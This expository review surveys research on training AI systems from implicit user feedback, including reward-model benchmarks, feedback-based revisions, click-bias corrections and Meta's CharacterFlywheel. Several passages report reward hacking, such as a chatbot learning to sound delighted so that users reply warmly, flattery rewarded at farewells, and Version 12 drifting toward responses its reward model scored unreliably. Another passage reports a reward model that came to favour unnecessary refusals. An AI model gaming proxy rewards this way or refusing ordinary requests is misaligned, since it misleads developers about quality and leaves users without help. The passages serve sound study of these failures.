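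On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models prefer correct answers to wrong ones with a more appealing style, the larger version of WildReward was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On the older RewardBench, however, WildReward scored 86.0% and the best conventional model scored 95.1%. The RM-Bench result could mean that users notice errors behind polished writing, or that gpt-oss-120b detects them. One experiment gives some support to the first explanation, since reward models trained on the same number of examples did consistently better when the messages came from ten times as many people. But a larger group also asks about a wider range of subjects, which could explain the improvement.

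Users often object when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues looked for negative reactions to justified refusals and corrected 572 labels, only about 0.3% of the dataset. With the corrections, the smaller version of WildReward preferred a refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without them. But the corrections also made it favour unnecessary refusals more often. On ordinary requests, it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

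### Scoring conversations with learned rubrics

Developers can have a language model derive the criteria for satisfaction from examples instead of writing them themselves. Lin, Neville and colleagues introduced one such method, SPUR, in 2024. According to *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), a language model goes through conversations in repeated rounds and writes rubrics, which are lists of signs that a user is satisfied or dissatisfied. It then uses the rubrics to assess other conversations. For a cooking assistant, the signs of dissatisfaction might include "the user repeats the number of guests", which a general list of keywords would not contain.

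*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) contains a prompt in the style of SPUR. The language model checks a conversation against both lists of rubrics and returns the numbers of those that match, a verdict of satisfied or dissatisfied, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence reason. A developer can see which rubrics led to the verdict and remove any that cause mistakes, which is much harder with a trained classifier. The confidence may be less useful, because Mixtral's output rarely indicated any uncertainty.

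The original method has no neutral verdict, so *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* treated satisfaction scores close to zero as neutral to compare it with other methods. The method then scored between 32.1 and 67.1 out of 100 on various measures across three collections of conversations. These results are mediocre, perhaps partly because of the added neutral class. Any method for reading ordinary chat logs needs such a class, though, because many messages express no opinion.

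| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Needs no extra model call | Misses complaints in unexpected words |
| Five-point label | Understands ordinary language | May mix the model's opinion with the user's |
| Learned rubrics | Adapts to a product and gives reasons | Has no natural place for neutral messages |

### Does the content of feedback help?

All of these scores discard most of what the user wrote. For example, "I said six people, not four" becomes a −1 or a 2, which doesn't record the number of guests. Liu and colleagues tested whether using the content would produce better training data. They took conversations in which the user had reacted negatively and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers, one based only on the original request and one based also on the old answer and the user's feedback. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B,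 to imitate the new answers.

GPT-4 graded the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both, but their scales differ.

| Source of conversations and model trained | MT-Bench, without feedback | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, without feedback | WildBench, with feedback |
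|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the feedback helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely. Negative feedback also didn't help to choose which conversations to rewrite. On WildBench, models trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests did slightly better than those trained on new answers to requests where the original answer drew negative feedback.

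Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the graders in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. Like Liu and colleagues, they had language models revise answers with and without the user's feedback, but they didn't train any models on the results. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised 1,000 answers from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the user's feedback and checked whether each revision had fixed the issue. Separately, it compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and chose the better one.

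| Results on real conversations | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Issues fixed without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Issues fixed with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision with feedback | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Same, where only that revision had fixed the issue | 34% | 54% |

The last row covers 215 cases for the large model and 274 for the small one in which only one of the two revisions had apparently solved the user's problem. The judge often chose the other revision or called a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that using LLM judges masks the benefit of feedback, partly because these judges favour improvements in style.

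They tested this more carefully with errors they had planted. Gemini 3 Flash altered good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in a computer program, and wrote the feedback a user might give. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 49.2% to 80.8% for the small one. For the small model, feedback that explained the fix added about 32 percentage points, feedback that only described the problem added 17, and feedback that just said "wrong" added 10. This supports keeping corrections separate from other complaints.

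The judge did better on planted errors, but it still had trouble with the large model's revisions. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose that revision 54.6% of the time for the large model and 80.8% for the small one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a judge struggles to recognise a fix it couldn't have found itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. Gemini was right 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without help, and 72.2% where it had needed feedback. But in an initial test with another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge preferred the successful revisions 95.2% of the time, so the bias isn't the same for every model.

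### How strong the reply is

The planted errors are good evidence that feedback helps a model repair a particular answer. The researchers knew what the errors were, and a person checked a sample of the automatic verdicts on whether revisions had fixed them, with agreement at a kappa of 0.81.

On real conversations, the kappa between the person and the model was only 0.24. If each considered half of the revisions successful, they would have agreed on just 62% of them. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one class, so if each considered 85% successful, they would have agreed on about 81%. In either case, the improvements from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% are much less certain than they look. The figures of 34% and 54% are also uncertain, because the same automatic check selected the cases in which the judge was supposedly wrong, and some of those may be mistakes in the check instead.

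The two tests also measure different things. One asks whether a revision does what the feedback asked, which favours revisions written with the feedback in view. In the other, the judge saw only the original conversation, so it could not take into account what the user asked for later. Liu and colleagues had already tried showing the feedback to the reward model that compared their rewritten answers, and the share of comparisons won by answers written with feedback rose from 19% to 48%. Hiding the feedback had therefore put those answers at a large disadvantage, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues would expect, but showing it did not put them ahead.

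A general bias against feedback can't fully explain Liu's benchmark results either, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks with the same instructions, and on MT-Bench it mostly favoured the models trained with feedback. The bias could be stronger on WildBench, whose questions are harder to judge. Human comparisons would help settle this, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found them too difficult because the answers were long and covered many specialised subjects. Neither Liu's experiments nor Don-Yehiya's reply shows that training on the content of feedback produces better answers to difficult requests.

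Such training can fail partly because much feedback applies only to the person who gave it. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions that it should be vegan. A model trained on that correction might start giving vegan recipes to everyone. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 47.9% of the real feedback as likely to improve the answer for other people with the same question, and a human reviewer accepted 86.1% of its labels in a sample of 165. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only feedback classified as helpful to others in their experiments, so their results are weak evidence about training on everything users write.

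Peng and colleagues removed personal preferences from one of their test sets, but their procedure for building the training data has no such step. An assistant that remembers each user separately, like the one Hao and colleagues built, can make better use of messages that express personal preferences, because it can remember that one person is vegan without changing the recipes it gives to anyone else.

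## Checking a signal against explicit ratings

A warm reply, a long visit or a complaint is useful as a reward only if it reflects the quality of the output. Developers can test this before training by collecting explicit ratings of some outputs and comparing them with what users did. Rating every output would be impractical, but a few hundred ratings can show whether a signal available for millions of outputs is worth using.

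### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has given 10,000 answers, and its developers want to reward it for getting warm replies from users. They first ask people to rate a random sample of the answers as good or bad. Ratings volunteered by users are a poor substitute because they don't come from a random sample. The raters should see the conversation up to the answer but not the user's reply. Someone who has read "perfect, thank you!" will probably think better of the answer, and warm replies will then seem to indicate quality partly because they influenced the ratings.

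At least two people should rate the same answers, so that the developers can measure agreement. They then compare how often users replied warmly to good and bad answers. Suppose that 70% of the answers are good, and that users reply warmly to 30% of the good answers and 15% of the bad ones. If the developers could rate all 10,000 answers, they would find:

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Share that are good |
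|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply | 2,100 | 450 | 82% |
| No warm reply | 4,900 | 2,550 | 66% |
| All answers | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% |

Warm replies are therefore informative, but less than the 82% suggests, because 70% of all answers are good anyway. The 82% also depends on how good the chatbot is. If only 40% of its answers were good, the figure would be 57% with the same users. The rates of 30% and 15% are easier to compare between products. The lack of a warm reply is very weak evidence of a bad answer, because most good answers don't get one either.

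A sample of 400 ratings would be enough to detect this difference of 15 percentage points, because the margin of error would be about 8 points. With 100 ratings, the margin would be about 17 points, and the developers might wrongly conclude that warmth was useless.

Careless ratings can also hide a real difference. If raters mislabel one answer in five at random, users will appear to reply warmly to 28.5% of good answers and 20.5% of bad ones, which shrinks the gap from 15 points to 8. Measuring agreement would reveal the problem, because two such raters would agree on only 68% of answers, a kappa of 0.32. The eBay experts who rated translated titles agreed even less.

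The developers then repeat the comparison within each topic. Suppose half of the answers are about recipes and half are about tax, and that 90% of the recipe answers and 50% of the tax answers are good. Users reply warmly to 41% of the recipe answers and 10% of the tax answers, regardless of how good the answer is. Across both topics, they still reply warmly to about 30% of good answers and 15% of bad ones, as before, but all of the difference comes from the topics. A chatbot trained on these replies would learn nothing about how to answer a tax question, although it might learn to steer conversations toward recipes.

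The stage of the conversation can mislead developers in the same way. People often say thank you as they leave, so final answers will get warmer replies than opening ones even if they are no better. Comparing opening answers only with other opening answers removes this effect. Each extra split requires more ratings, because the margin of error depends on the number of answers in each group.

Finally, the developers train the chatbot on the signal and have the result rated by new people who don't know which version wrote each answer. Suppose the chatbot has learned to sound delighted by every question, and users now reply warmly to 30% of its bad answers as well as 30% of its good ones. If 70% of its 10,000 answers are still good, 2,100 good answers and 900 bad ones will get warm replies. Good answers then make up 70% of those that get warm replies, the same as for all answers, so a warm reply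 no longer provides any information about quality. The share of answers that get a warm reply has still risen from 25.5% to 30%, which looks like progress, and the developers couldn't detect the problem from ratings of the old answers.

### Thirty cues compared with votes

Jaques and colleagues carried out much of this procedure in their 2020 study. They trained more than 40 chatbots of various designs and put them online for people to talk to. After removing profanity, invalid messages and single-character replies, they had 45,179 exchanges. Users could vote each of the chatbot's messages up or down. For each of 30 possible rewards, the researchers compared the average scores of messages with upvotes, downvotes and no votes.

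They built their combined reward from eight of the 30. Only two of these, sentiment and laughter, measure how the user reacted. Two others measure how closely the chatbot's message resembles the user's in wording or meaning. A developer can calculate the other four without any users, because they depend on the chatbot alone: whether it asks questions, how cheerful it sounds, and how little it repeats itself within a message and over the conversation.

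Upvoted messages did not score higher on conversation length, a common measure of engagement. This may be partly because the scoring formula gives almost no credit to messages early in a long chat. The length of the user's reply was another candidate signal that did not make the final eight.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Users voted rarely, and testing 30 useless cues at the usual 5% level will let about one or two pass by luck. The votes also don't fully explain which cues the researchers chose. The study's appendix lists the chatbot's laughter, but not asking questions, among the cues that tracked votes, yet the final reward includes questions and omits the chatbot's laughter. The researchers also seem to have pooled messages from all the chatbots. If some chatbots were both more cheerful and better at conversation, cheerfulness would track votes even if it did nothing to improve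 a message, just as warmth did with recipes and tax.

### Chatbots trained on one cue at a time

For the final step of the procedure, Jaques and colleagues trained separate versions of a chatbot, each on a single reward, and recruited new people to talk to them. Each person exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot and then rated it from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second chatbot, which had extra training in following the sentiment and meaning of a conversation. The total in the table is the sum of the five ratings, so it can range from 5 to 35. A dash means the researchers did not report that combination.

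| Reward | Quality, first chatbot | Total, first chatbot | Quality, second chatbot | Total, second chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 2.65 | 16.03 | 3.11 | 18.59 |
| Little repetition by the chatbot | 2.48 | 15.48 | – | – |
| Words shared with the user | 2.58 | 14.60 | – | – |
| Users' votes | 2.53 | 14.53 | 2.14 | 13.00 |
| Positive user sentiment | 2.60 | 14.40 | 2.47 | 15.40 |
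| User laughter | 2.53 | 14.28 | 1.96 | 12.98 |
| Questions from the chatbot | 2.43 | 14.05 | 2.29 | 14.71 |
| Meaning similar to the user's message | 2.05 | 12.85 | – | – |
| Cheerful messages from the chatbot | 1.90 | 12.05 | – | – |
| Long conversations | – | – | 2.20 | 13.57 |
| Long user replies | – | – | 2.11 | 13.70 |

Jaques and colleagues conclude that implicit signals outperform votes. The results for the first chatbot give this almost no support. The version trained on user sentiment scored 2.60 for quality and the version trained on votes scored 2.53, but both figures have a margin of error of about 0.5. The version trained on votes had a slightly higher total score. The reward with the highest total, avoiding repetition, measures the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's, so its success is not evidence for implicit signals.

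The second chatbot provides better evidence. Training on user sentiment led to a total 2.4 points higher than training on votes, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points if the ratings are independent. But sentiment was the best of seven alternatives to votes, and laughter did no better than votes. User sentiment may well be a better reward than votes when votes are scarce, but these results give little reason to think that implicit signals in general are better.

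Votes were also a weak baseline, since there were too few of them for the chatbot to learn much. The version trained on votes received no more upvotes than the others. The result could be different for a product with plenty of votes.

A cue that tracked votes in the old conversations did not always make a good reward. Upvoted messages tended to be cheerful, but the version trained to be cheerful had the lowest scores. Rewarding long conversations or long replies worked about as well as rewarding laughter, though only laughter was among the eight chosen cues. Every trained version of the second chatbot scored below the original, as with the first chatbot. Comparing signals with existing votes can help eliminate bad ones, but developers still need to rate the resulting chatbot.

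### Predicting satisfaction with search results and AI summaries

Search researchers were already comparing behaviour with ratings in 2005. In *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, Fox, Karnawat and colleagues tested whether the two were associated. They wanted an alternative to explicit feedback, partly because asking for it can change how people search. They examined satisfaction with individual pages and with whole search sessions, and later researchers cite their work for the idea that a long visit to a page is a sign of satisfaction.

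That idea is less reliable when a search engine puts an AI-written summary above the results. If someone reads the summary and then spends two minutes on a page below it, the summary may have left out what they needed, or it may have answered their question and made them curious about something else. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well behaviour predicts satisfaction with such summaries. Their main dataset contains 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users of a search engine whose owner they don't name. Users could rate the summary from one to five in a pop-up below it. The researchers also collected 554 queries from 31 people in a laboratory study.

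For each query, the logs recorded how long the user viewed the summary and the results, which pages they opened and for how long, and what they searched for next. Wang and colleagues gave a language model these logs, the query, the summary and the text of the pages. The model interpreted each behaviour separately, labelled it as a sign of satisfaction, a sign of dissatisfaction or neutral, and then predicted the user's rating. During training, they rewarded the model for predicting ratings accurately and for matching a larger model's labels. To decide which labels mattered, they had the larger model repeat its prediction with each behaviour removed in turn, and kept the labels for behaviours whose removal changed the predicted rating by at least one point.

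| Method of predicting ratings in the search logs | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Rule based on clicks and reformulation | 0.18 |
| Rule based on dwell time | 0.29 |
| Best method that ignored behaviour | 0.37 |
| Best conventional classifier that used behaviour | 0.41 |
| Trained language model that interpreted each behaviour | 0.46 |

The simple rules from ordinary search did worse than a language model that judged the summary without seeing users' behaviour. But behaviour helped when a model could interpret it in context. In a test without the special training, removing behaviour from the model's input reduced the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35 in the search logs and from 0.41 to 0.29 in the laboratory data. Removing the summary instead reduced it to 0.36 and 0.17, so the summary mattered about as much as behaviour in the search logs and more in the laboratory data.

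One user searched for "Conference poster layout", viewed the summary for 43 seconds, and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". A rule that treats a new query as a failure would count this against the summary. The trained model inferred that the user had adopted the two-column layout the summary recommended, which was a good sign, and that the long viewing time might mean the summary was wordy. The user had in fact complained that the summary was too verbose, but not that it missed the point.

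The model is much less reliable than this example suggests. Its average error was 1.08 points on the five-point scale, and a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about 21% of the variation in ratings. Users also gave reasons for their ratings, and the model's interpretations included at least one of those reasons in only half of the test cases. The users who chose to answer the rating pop-up may not be typical, and the pop-up itself may have affected how long they looked at the summary. Wang and colleagues suggest using the predictions as a reward for training a system that writes summaries, but they haven't tried it. The predictions might be useful for comparing averages over thousands of queries, since many of the individual errors would cancel out, but a model trained to maximise the predictions could learn to exploit those errors.

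### Ratings are also a proxy

All these tests use ratings as the standard, but a rating is only a proxy for quality. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax deadline can tell whether the answer is clear and polite, but often can't tell whether the date is right. An expert can check the date but may not know what the user wanted. Developers who rely on one kind of rater will favour signals that reflect what those raters can judge, so using both users and experts is worthwhile where the budget allows.

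People also introduce errors when they give ratings. Their attention may drift after the fifteenth question in a row, or they may give the answer they think the researchers want. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say for reasons like these. A weak association between behaviour and ratings can therefore mean that the behaviour is uninformative, that the ratings are careless, or that the two measure different parts of quality. Comparing the behaviour with a later outcome can help. Han and colleagues did this when they compared Love Reactions with whether users returned, though returning is also a behaviour.

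### When people do more than they want to

Behaviour and considered preferences can differ even if researchers measure both perfectly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps at a party. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

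They turn this into a mathematical model of someone browsing posts or videos. The user has a reflective side, which decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive side, which sometimes moves on to the next item before the reflective side can object. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side while it remains interested, and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability q. The impulsive side takes over with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. The averages for a session are

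items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the last term covers the items the user views after they would have liked to stop. The user gets nothing from these items and loses the time spent on them. If the net value is negative, the user doesn't open the app.

With v = 1.6 and W = 1, two sessions of the same length can have very different values:

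| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |

A company that sees only session lengths can't tell the last two apart. An A/B test against the original content would show the same 60% increase in items viewed for both, although one improves the user's experience and the other makes it worthless.

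Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only the moreishness of its content, maximising session length leaves the user with zero net value. Making the content more moreish lengthens sessions until the user's net value falls to zero, and any further increase makes them quit. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then vanish, with no warning in the session lengths. This happens even if the company wants to help its users but mistakes what they do for what they want.

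Moreish content can also be better. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.6 + 0.8p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions grow from 5 items to 6 and their value grows from 3 to 4. As p rises further, the value falls, reaching zero when sessions average about 11.5 items. A company that compared session length with ratings early on would correctly find that longer sessions were better. If it then trained its system to lengthen sessions, it could pass the point where sessions are most valuable without noticing. This is a good reason to repeat the ratings at intervals during training, not only at the end.

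The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that moreishness stays constant during a session and that users can accurately predict how much value they will get from one. It also counts only the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants. That seems right for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less so for someone who planned to read one page of a novel and happily stayed up to finish it.

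### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this kind of gap on Twitter. The study covered 806 American users in February 2023, when Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that this algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

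Twitter's own experiments had already shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site than the chronological order did. But participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small (researchers often describe 0.2 as small), but they have opposite signs. Someone who compared only the overall averages would conclude that engagement and stated preferences roughly agreed, and would miss the conflict over political tweets. This is why the procedure includes a comparison within each topic.

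The content of the tweets may explain this. Participants thought the political tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) than those in the chronological order. The algorithm's choices also showed more hostility towards the participant's political opponents or allies and made participants feel worse about their opponents. Anger may make people reply or linger without making them want more such tweets. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a 2026 study of the same platform under its new name, proposes a similar explanation for a mismatch between the feed and users' values. Democrats in particular may reply to posts to argue with them, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. The study's results fit this account, but it did not test whether the replies change what the algorithm shows.

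The comparison depends on survey answers, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that rating about twenty tweets may have tired participants. The researchers removed anyone who failed attention checks. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study captured only one moment, so it doesn't show how people's preferences or the algorithm's choices develop over time.

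Optimising for ratings would also have side effects. Milli and colleagues selected each person's ten highest-rated tweets and found less anger and hostility in them than in the algorithm's selection. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the person's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People also chose to see fewer tweets from their political opponents. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced the problem, and a larger pool of tweets might have offered more civil ones.

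Companies can combine behavioural signals with explicit ratings. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many platforms already ask some users about individual posts, train models to predict the answers, and use the predictions to rank posts. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to return. Engagement still influences ranking the most, partly because survey answers are much rarer and harder to predict.

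## Correcting for who reacts, when and to what

A signal that agrees with ratings can still mislead if the log records it unevenly. Users can react only to outputs they have seen, and whether they react depends on who they are and when they see the output. Developers can correct some of these distortions if they know enough about how the log was produced.

### Position bias

Position bias is people's tendency to click search results near the top, even when better ones are further down. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) measured it by tracking students' eye movements, with usable recordings from 29 of them, as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. Only five or six results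 fitted on the screen, and the ones below got much less attention.

The first result might simply have been better. To find out, the researchers showed each student in a second group of 22 one of three orders: Google's normal order, the top two results swapped, or the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges decided which results looked more relevant.

On the normal and swapped pages, when the judges considered the first of the two results more relevant, students who clicked only one of them chose the first 34 times and the second twice. When the judges considered the second more relevant, students chose the first 15 times and the second 9 times. If position had no effect, students would have chosen the more relevant result about equally often in both cases. The counts are small, and some of the clicks came from the same student, but the gap is large.

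Clicks also depend on the other results. On the reversed pages, students clicked results that the judges considered less relevant on average, so a click may mean only that a result was the best available.

Joachims and colleagues therefore suggest treating clicks as comparisons. People mostly read down the list, so someone who clicks the third result but not the second probably saw both and preferred the third. In the first group, these comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. But the comparisons can only show that a user preferred a lower result to a higher one. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that a system trained on them tends to reverse the list.

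### Inverse propensity weighting

The 2016 paper uses a different correction, inverse propensity weighting, which gives a click more weight if the user was less likely to see the result. Suppose a search engine shows two results 1,000 times each:

| Result | Chance that a user sees it | Clicks | Clicks divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, near the top | 90% | 90 | 100 |
| B, further down | 30% | 45 | 150 |

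Result A has twice as many clicks as result B, but only because more people saw it. If everyone had seen both results, A would have received about 100 clicks and B about 150.

To see why this works, let e be the chance that a user sees the result, known as its propensity, and let r be the chance that someone who sees it clicks. The chance of a click is then e × r. If c is 1 when the user clicks and 0 otherwise, the average value of c/e is

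E[c / e] = (e × r) / e = r

The effect of position cancels out, leaving 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B. The correction also works if a result changes position from day to day, because each click is divided by the chance that a user looks at the position it came from. When developers train a ranking model, each click on A counts as 1.11 examples and each click on B as 3.33. Results without clicks need no label, which is useful because the user may never have seen them.

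The log doesn't record what users saw, so developers have to estimate the propensities. Joachims and colleagues ran a week-long experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one from a random position. If 20% of users click a result when it is at the top and 5% click it when it is in sixth place, users are about a quarter as likely to see a result in sixth place as one at the top. Developers need only these ratios, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which ranking is best.

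They then trained one model on weighted clicks and another on raw clicks, using 21 days of logs. To compare them, they mixed results from both models into a single list and recorded which model's results users clicked more. The model trained on weighted clicks won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. It also beat the site's hand-tuned ranking by 87 to 48.

### When the weighting fails

Tiny propensities make the estimates unstable. If users see a result once in 100 showings, a single accidental click counts as 100. Developers often set a minimum propensity, such as 0.1, so that no click counts as more than ten. This undervalues results in the least visible positions but makes the estimates steadier. In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could be damaging. With few clicks, using the raw data worked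 better than weighting without a minimum, but the weighted method kept improving as clicks were added, while the raw one hardly did.

The formula also assumes that position affects only whether people see a result. The eye-tracking study suggests that people trust Google's order and favour the first result among those they have seen. Dividing by one number for each position can correct for this only if trust increases clicks on good and bad results by the same proportion.

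A test on the Chinese search engine Baidu was much less encouraging than the one on scientific articles. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, estimated position bias in Baidu's logs in four ways and found it strong each time. Correcting for it made models better at predicting clicks but didn't consistently improve their rankings as judged by experts. When they trained language models from scratch, inverse propensity weighting lowered the ranking score from 7.25 to 6.30 with one training method and from 8.48 to 7.45 with another. A random order scores about 6.7. A standard word-matching formula that uses no click data scored higher than all of their click-trained ranking models.

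Hager and colleagues couldn't establish why. The experts rated many results from far down the list, but the training data covered only the top ten. Also, weighting can at best recover what users would have clicked if they had seen every result, and experts may not consider those results the most relevant.

Weighting cannot correct for outputs that a system never shows. For a system that writes text, the propensity is the chance that the old system produced a particular output. Commercial translation services usually show only their most probable translation because, as *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) explains, they don't want to risk showing users a worse one. The propensity of that translation is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. All other translations have a propensity of 0, so there are no user reactions to them to weight.

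Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, describe how training on such a log can go wrong. Suppose it contains a translation of one sentence with a reward of 0.9 and a translation of another with a reward of 0.2. If the new system gives these translations probabilities p and q, simple training maximises

0.9p + 0.2q

The maximum is at p = q = 1, so the system learns to reproduce the bad translation along with the good one. One remedy is to divide by the total probability:

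(0.9p + 0.2q) / (p + q)

Reproducing both translations now scores 0.55, while reproducing only the good one scores 0.9. But a difficult sentence may have no translation that earns more than 0.5, and training with this formula would then make even the best one less likely. A second remedy adds a model that estimates the rewards of translations missing from the log. With these remedies, training improved translations by up to 2 BLEU points. However, Lawrence and colleagues simulated the feedback using reference translations, which are much more reliable than users' reactions.

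It is safer to vary the outputs slightly for a small share of users and record each output's probability. Many chatbots already vary their answers because they choose words partly at random. To judge a new model from an old model's log, developers weight each answer by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. For long answers, these weights can become very large. If the new model makes each of an answer's 100 tokens 5% more likely, that answer gets a weight of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130.

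### Four biases in Meta's chat logs

In a conversation, users' reactions depend heavily on the timing and the subject. *CharacterFlywheel* describes this problem in unusual detail, covering 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained separate models to predict five reactions to a message: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a love emoji and written feedback. Only continuing is an implicit signal, but several of the biases the researchers found could affect both implicit and explicit feedback.

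In a small study, the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up correlated highly with the scores of Meta's main reward model, which was trained on annotators' choices between pairs of responses. But the researchers concluded that four biases made the predictions unsuitable as a direct reward.

Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. Someone planning a birthday dinner might ignore "Does anyone have allergies?" and then praise the menu, even though the question made the menu better. A model trained on these reactions learns to favour long answers over questions. Developers could assign some of the credit for the menu to the earlier question, although the log doesn't show how much the question helped.

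Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them a good night. Flattery is common at that point, so the model learned to reward it. Leaving farewells out of the training data would help.

The balance of positive and negative reactions varied between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a model can predict many reactions by recognising the type alone. Suppose 20% of role-play messages and 5% of images get a thumbs-up. A role-play message with a predicted rate of 15% is then below average for its type, and an image with a predicted rate of 8% is above average, but the raw predictions rank the message higher. Subtracting each type's average gives the message −5 percentage points and the image +3, which ranks the image higher.

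Finally, the models relied too much on the mood of earlier messages. If a user has been enjoying a conversation for ten minutes, they will probably react well to the next message even if it is dull. Developers could train a second model to predict the reaction from the conversation alone and subtract its prediction:

reward = P(s | x, y) − P(s | x)

As before, s is the reaction, x is the conversation so far and y is the new message. This correction removes the average effect of the mood and the type of conversation. It doesn't remove a preference for flattery or long answers, because flattery and length are features of the message.

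Meta's published remedies were more limited. When selecting conversations for training, it required at least 10% to be opening exchanges and capped each character's share at 3%. The cap stops popular characters from dominating the data, but neither rule changes how often users react to each type of message.

The main reward model also gave lower scores in longer conversations, so when the researchers selected the lowest-scoring conversations for extra training, they got four times too many involving role-play and romance. They switched to selecting conversations where the scores of several possible responses varied most, because this variation depends less on the subject.

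### What happened with version 12

A reward model's scores can diverge from users' behaviour, as they did for Version 12. The reward model scored Version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, compared with 50–65% for most successful versions, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. In a seven-day A/B test, average engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the share of the test period in which users were active hardly changed (+0.05%). Version 11 had raised these two measures by 18.2% and 4.47%.

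*CharacterFlywheel* reports that training had pushed the chatbot towards responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. Version 12 also used too many emojis. In a separate experiment, the researchers hid emojis from the reward model, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so correcting the reward alone wasn't enough.

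Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the results for users and internal testers, as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. Three successes after one failure are only weak evidence for setting the limit at exactly 65%, but the gap between users and testers seems a useful warning because developers can check it before release.

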